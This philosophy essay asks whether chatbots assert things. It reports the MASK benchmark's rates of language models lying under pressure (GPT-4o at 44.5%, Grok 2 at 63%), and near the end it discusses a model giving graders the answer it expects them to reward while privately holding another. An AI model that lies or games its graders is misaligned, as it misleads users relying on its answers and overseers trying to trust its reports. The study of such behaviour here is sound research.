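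Unlike the recording, a coding assistant can respond to a challenge. Williams and Bayne say we expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable objections, explain why she thinks it true, not contradict it a moment later, and withdraw it if someone shows that it has no support. They think that advanced chatbots do all this impressively well, though far from perfectly. An agent can also run line 47 and report what happened.

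One objection is that commitments also give other people the right to complain, so there must be someone to complain to. If the secretary opens a new conversation the next day, the same model may deny what it told her, and it is hard to say who has broken a commitment. The models that gave in to Sokol and colleagues had a different fault. They withdrew claims without good reasons, and Brandom holds that a speaker owes listeners good reasons for withdrawing a claim as well as for making it.

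According to Timothy Williamson, assertion is the speech act governed by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it, much as chess is the game governed by the rules of chess. People often break the rule, but they are still asserting when they do. The rule explains why "How do you know?" is always a fair challenge, and why it seems wrong to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose when you know only that it is very likely to. Other philosophers say that the rule requires only belief, justification or truth.

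A thermometer can give a false reading without breaking any such rule, so we need to know what makes the rule apply to a speaker. If a speaker must have some understanding of the rule, Williams and Bayne think LLMs may qualify, because their behaviour mostly conforms to it and so they may have learned it implicitly. Another possibility is that people impose the rule from outside. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) imagines a citizen who asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that the chatbot's record of reliability doesn't entitle it to give a flat yes or no, which requires grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, for whom asserting a theorem required having a proof of it. Requiring such grounds would be a sensible rule for anyone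 running such a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot asserts anything.

### What a chatbot has to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement, since their outputs only have to be probable continuations of a text. Models with further training for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models can't be sanctioned.

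As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctioning a speaker involves three things. Listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. We can track a chatbot's credibility, and human ratings during training arguably make it sensitive to our opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It is sensitive to our opinion of it, but nobody would say that we had punished it or that its readings were assertions about the weather.

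Butlin and Viebahn don't say exactly what would make something bad for a system, but they suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. A shallow theorist could answer that Frankish's chatbot does care about something, because it wants to play the chat game well. But by that reasoning Dennett's thermostat also cares about something, since it has wants in the same thin sense. Butlin and Viebahn therefore need a richer notion of caring, and anyone who thinks that thin desires are the only kind will not accept their argument.

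A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, holds that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it. That is a good reason to want a person's name on a report that an LLM drafted. But the writer of an anonymous letter stakes no reputation and can still assert, truly or falsely, that the treasurer is stealing. Butlin and Viebahn might reply that we could sanction her if we found out who she was.

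Williams and Bayne give an answer between yes and no, comparing chatbots to toddlers. A child who answers "zoo!" when her father asks what she did today seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand the word, she has a limited grasp of what her father knows, and it isn't really bad for her if he stops taking her word for things. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with different strengths and weaknesses. A chatbot probably has a better grasp than the child of many concepts and of the norms of assertion.

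Part of their case is that chatbots seem to use sentences for different purposes, such as asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting people and making things up on request. We worry when a chatbot gives a false answer about a medicine, but not when it puts the same sentence in a short story, which suggests that we take only the answer as a claim. Frankish would say that the request for a story has changed the rules of the game. But he still needs some difference between the two uses of the sentence, and a critic could say that "assertion" refers to that difference.

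The philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that assertion comes in degrees, any more than promising or betting does. Their objection isn't decisive, because the capacities behind assertion clearly do come in degrees. Another weakness of comparing chatbots to toddlers is that nothing guarantees a chatbot will come to answer for what it says, as a toddler will in a few years. Adults treat a toddler's "zoo!" as a report partly because they are teaching her to make reports.

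### Speaking for the company

Perhaps the club, rather than the agent, is making an assertion in the email to the secretary. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed a view of this kind in 2013. He describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She says the words, but he is the one asking. In the same way, a company might assert things through its chatbot, without anyone having to show that the chatbot understood or intended anything.

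Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot usually isn't speaking on anyone's behalf. Nobody at OpenAI had composed or approved the sentence about Balzac's wedding, and probably nobody there had a view about it. The proposal that AI systems speak for someone else works better for Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues. Few conversations with chatbots involve such an endorsement.

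Williams and Bayne also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some people who speak for others read from a script, and then only the person they represent asserts anything. Others, such as a press officer taking questions, have to work out what their employer would say. A press officer makes her own assertions about her employer's position, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. Chatbots do far more than read from a script, but if they are like press officers, we still have to ask whether they can make assertions of their own.

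The dilemma may matter less in practice than it seems to. Suppose a railway's website chatbot tells Sally that her ticket to Berdychiv is refundable. The railway ought to give her the refund, whether or not the chatbot understands refunds, because it put the chatbot there to answer such questions. If she then asks where Balzac was married, the chatbot's answer doesn't commit the railway to anything. A company can speak through a chatbot on the subjects it has chosen the chatbot to represent it on. On other subjects, the chatbot's replies are nobody's claims unless they are the chatbot's own.

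Some lawyers and policy writers connect companies with their chatbots' output more broadly. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) treats a developer's choices about training data, fine-tuning and guardrails as expressive decisions. They may be, but a newspaper editor also makes expressive decisions about which letters to print, without asserting their contents. Responsibility doesn't depend on assertion either, since a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty kettle.

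### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that they do. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, chatbots don't even perform what Austin called a locutionary act, the act of saying something meaningful.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention helped to determine what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman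 could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If nobody intended any of these readings, there is no fact about which is correct.

They then extend the argument to all words. Sounds and marks have meaning only by convention, and conventions vary. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. They argue that an LLM has no such intentions, so nothing it produces has a literal meaning. They accept that its outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them.

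Millière and Buckner survey several replies. Many philosophers think that a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to the original naming, and on this view ChatGPT's "Balzac" could inherit its reference from ChatGPT's training text. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea, required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as before. Koch (2025) argues that an LLM's design can substitute for this intention, because engineers built the LLM to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, arguing in part that young children refer to things without meeting it. Borg (2025) holds that an LLM's words keep the meanings they have in the wider community.

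These replies are plausible for "Balzac" but less helpful for "bat", because the community uses that word in both senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that Sita could defer to somebody else. If she overheard the sentence and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, what she reports depends on what the first speaker meant. But when an LLM composes a new sentence about a bat, there is no first speaker for it to defer to.

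A better reply is that something inside the model may settle which kind of bat it is writing about. Millière and Buckner explain that an LLM's attention mechanism builds a representation of each word from its context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the mechanism can connect "it" with "class". Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and then describes its wings. Researchers could check whether the model's representation of "bat" already resembled its representations of animals, and whether changing that representation would make the model write about cricket instead. If so, that state would select the meaning, as Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that the state isn't an intention to communicate, but the bat example shows only that something about the speaker has to select a meaning. They would need a further argument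 that only a communicative intention can do this. If a model has no state that favours either reading, as might happen with the red glasses, their conclusion about that sentence seems right.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but thinks they have meaning within a game of make-believe. On this view, we treat the chatbot as a speaker, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine, and we can still learn about the world by playing. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot different from a calculator only in being a better prop, when it also seems substantively closer to a human speaker. Many users would also be surprised to learn that they were pretending.

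### One answer under pressure and another when asked

Whether chatbots assert things affects how we should describe an experiment on lying. By the usual definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and wants someone to accept as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what 30 models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally.

Their benchmark contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt gives the model some reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations, the experimenters ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, the experimenters count them as the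 model's belief. Another LLM works out what each reply commits the model to. The model has lied if it made a definite statement under pressure that conflicts with its belief. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model had no consistent belief. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%.

The table gives the results for four of the models. Accuracy is how often the model's neutral answers were correct.

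| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more often. Part of the reason is that a model without consistent beliefs, such as the small Llama model, can hardly contradict them. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, the tendency became weaker but didn't disappear.

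They also ran each pressure prompt ten times on most of the models. GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of the examples. If it had had the same 44.5% chance of lying on every run of every example, the figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.445)¹⁰ ≈ 99.7%

so whether it lied depended mostly on the situation and much less on chance.

These rates don't show how often the models lied in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build MASK, people wrote the prompts while trying to get particular models to lie, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts asked for the falsehood directly, and in the disinformation category about half did.

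More recent models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 73.4%, if these rates were calculated as Ren and colleagues mainly did, by subtracting the percentage of lies from 100. Some of the improvement could come from models answering evasively instead of lying, or from developers training them on similar situations.

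### Insincere, or only in another context?

On Frankish's view, none of these replies was a lie, because none was an assertion. Someone who thinks chatbots do make assertions still has to show that the models wanted anyone to believe them. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check for it separately. This works better for categories in which the model states a falsehood directly to a user than for those in which it drafts something a person could use to deceive others. A speechwriter who knowingly puts a false poverty figure into a candidate's speech has done something wrong, but the candidate tells the lie.

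The models might also have changed their minds under pressure, as Gemini may have done when its system prompt told it that it was Qwen. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question, meant to free it from the pressure, about whether its previous answer had been honest. Its answers matched their verdict in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie, so GPT-4o usually kept track of which of its statements were false. But this doesn't show whether it was lying or acting, because an actor offstage will also tell you that his lines weren't true.

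Cohen's distinction allows a third description. Perhaps the model accepts the false figure as a premise for its work as a campaign assistant and states what it accepts, as the lawyer does in court. MASK would count the lawyer as a liar if she privately thought her client guilty. The comparison holds only when the audience knows what sort of statement to expect. A user who can't see the system prompt and asks a straightforward question has no reason to think the model is arguing a case or playing a part. A false answer misleads her even if the model was only playing a part, and it would mislead her just as badly if Frankish were right and the model had asserted nothing.

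Another result suggests that whether a model lies depends on more than the context. Ren and colleagues used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how much each model valued honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less often on MASK. Every model faced the same situations, so the differences in how often they lied must come from the models. But a preference for returning wallets doesn't show that a model understands a particular reply as a claim.

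An experimenter could separate lying from acting by varying what the model is told about its user. In one version, the user has read the system prompt and is enjoying the performance. In another, she is about to make an expensive decision based on the answer. A model that is only acting should drop the part when it learns that she is relying on the answer, as a decent actor would. If the model instead keeps to the false figure and adds details tailored to convince her, it is behaving much more like a liar.

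Training creates a harder case, in which a model works out that one answer is right but gives another because it expects the people or programs marking it to want that one. A student does the same if she thinks her textbook is out of date but gives the textbook's answer in an exam. She may not be lying, because an exam partly tests what the course taught. But her answer affects only her mark, whereas rewarding the model's answer may make the model more likely to give it to people who want the truth. Asking the model the same question after training, in a conversation where nobody is marking it, would help to show whether it had kept its own view.
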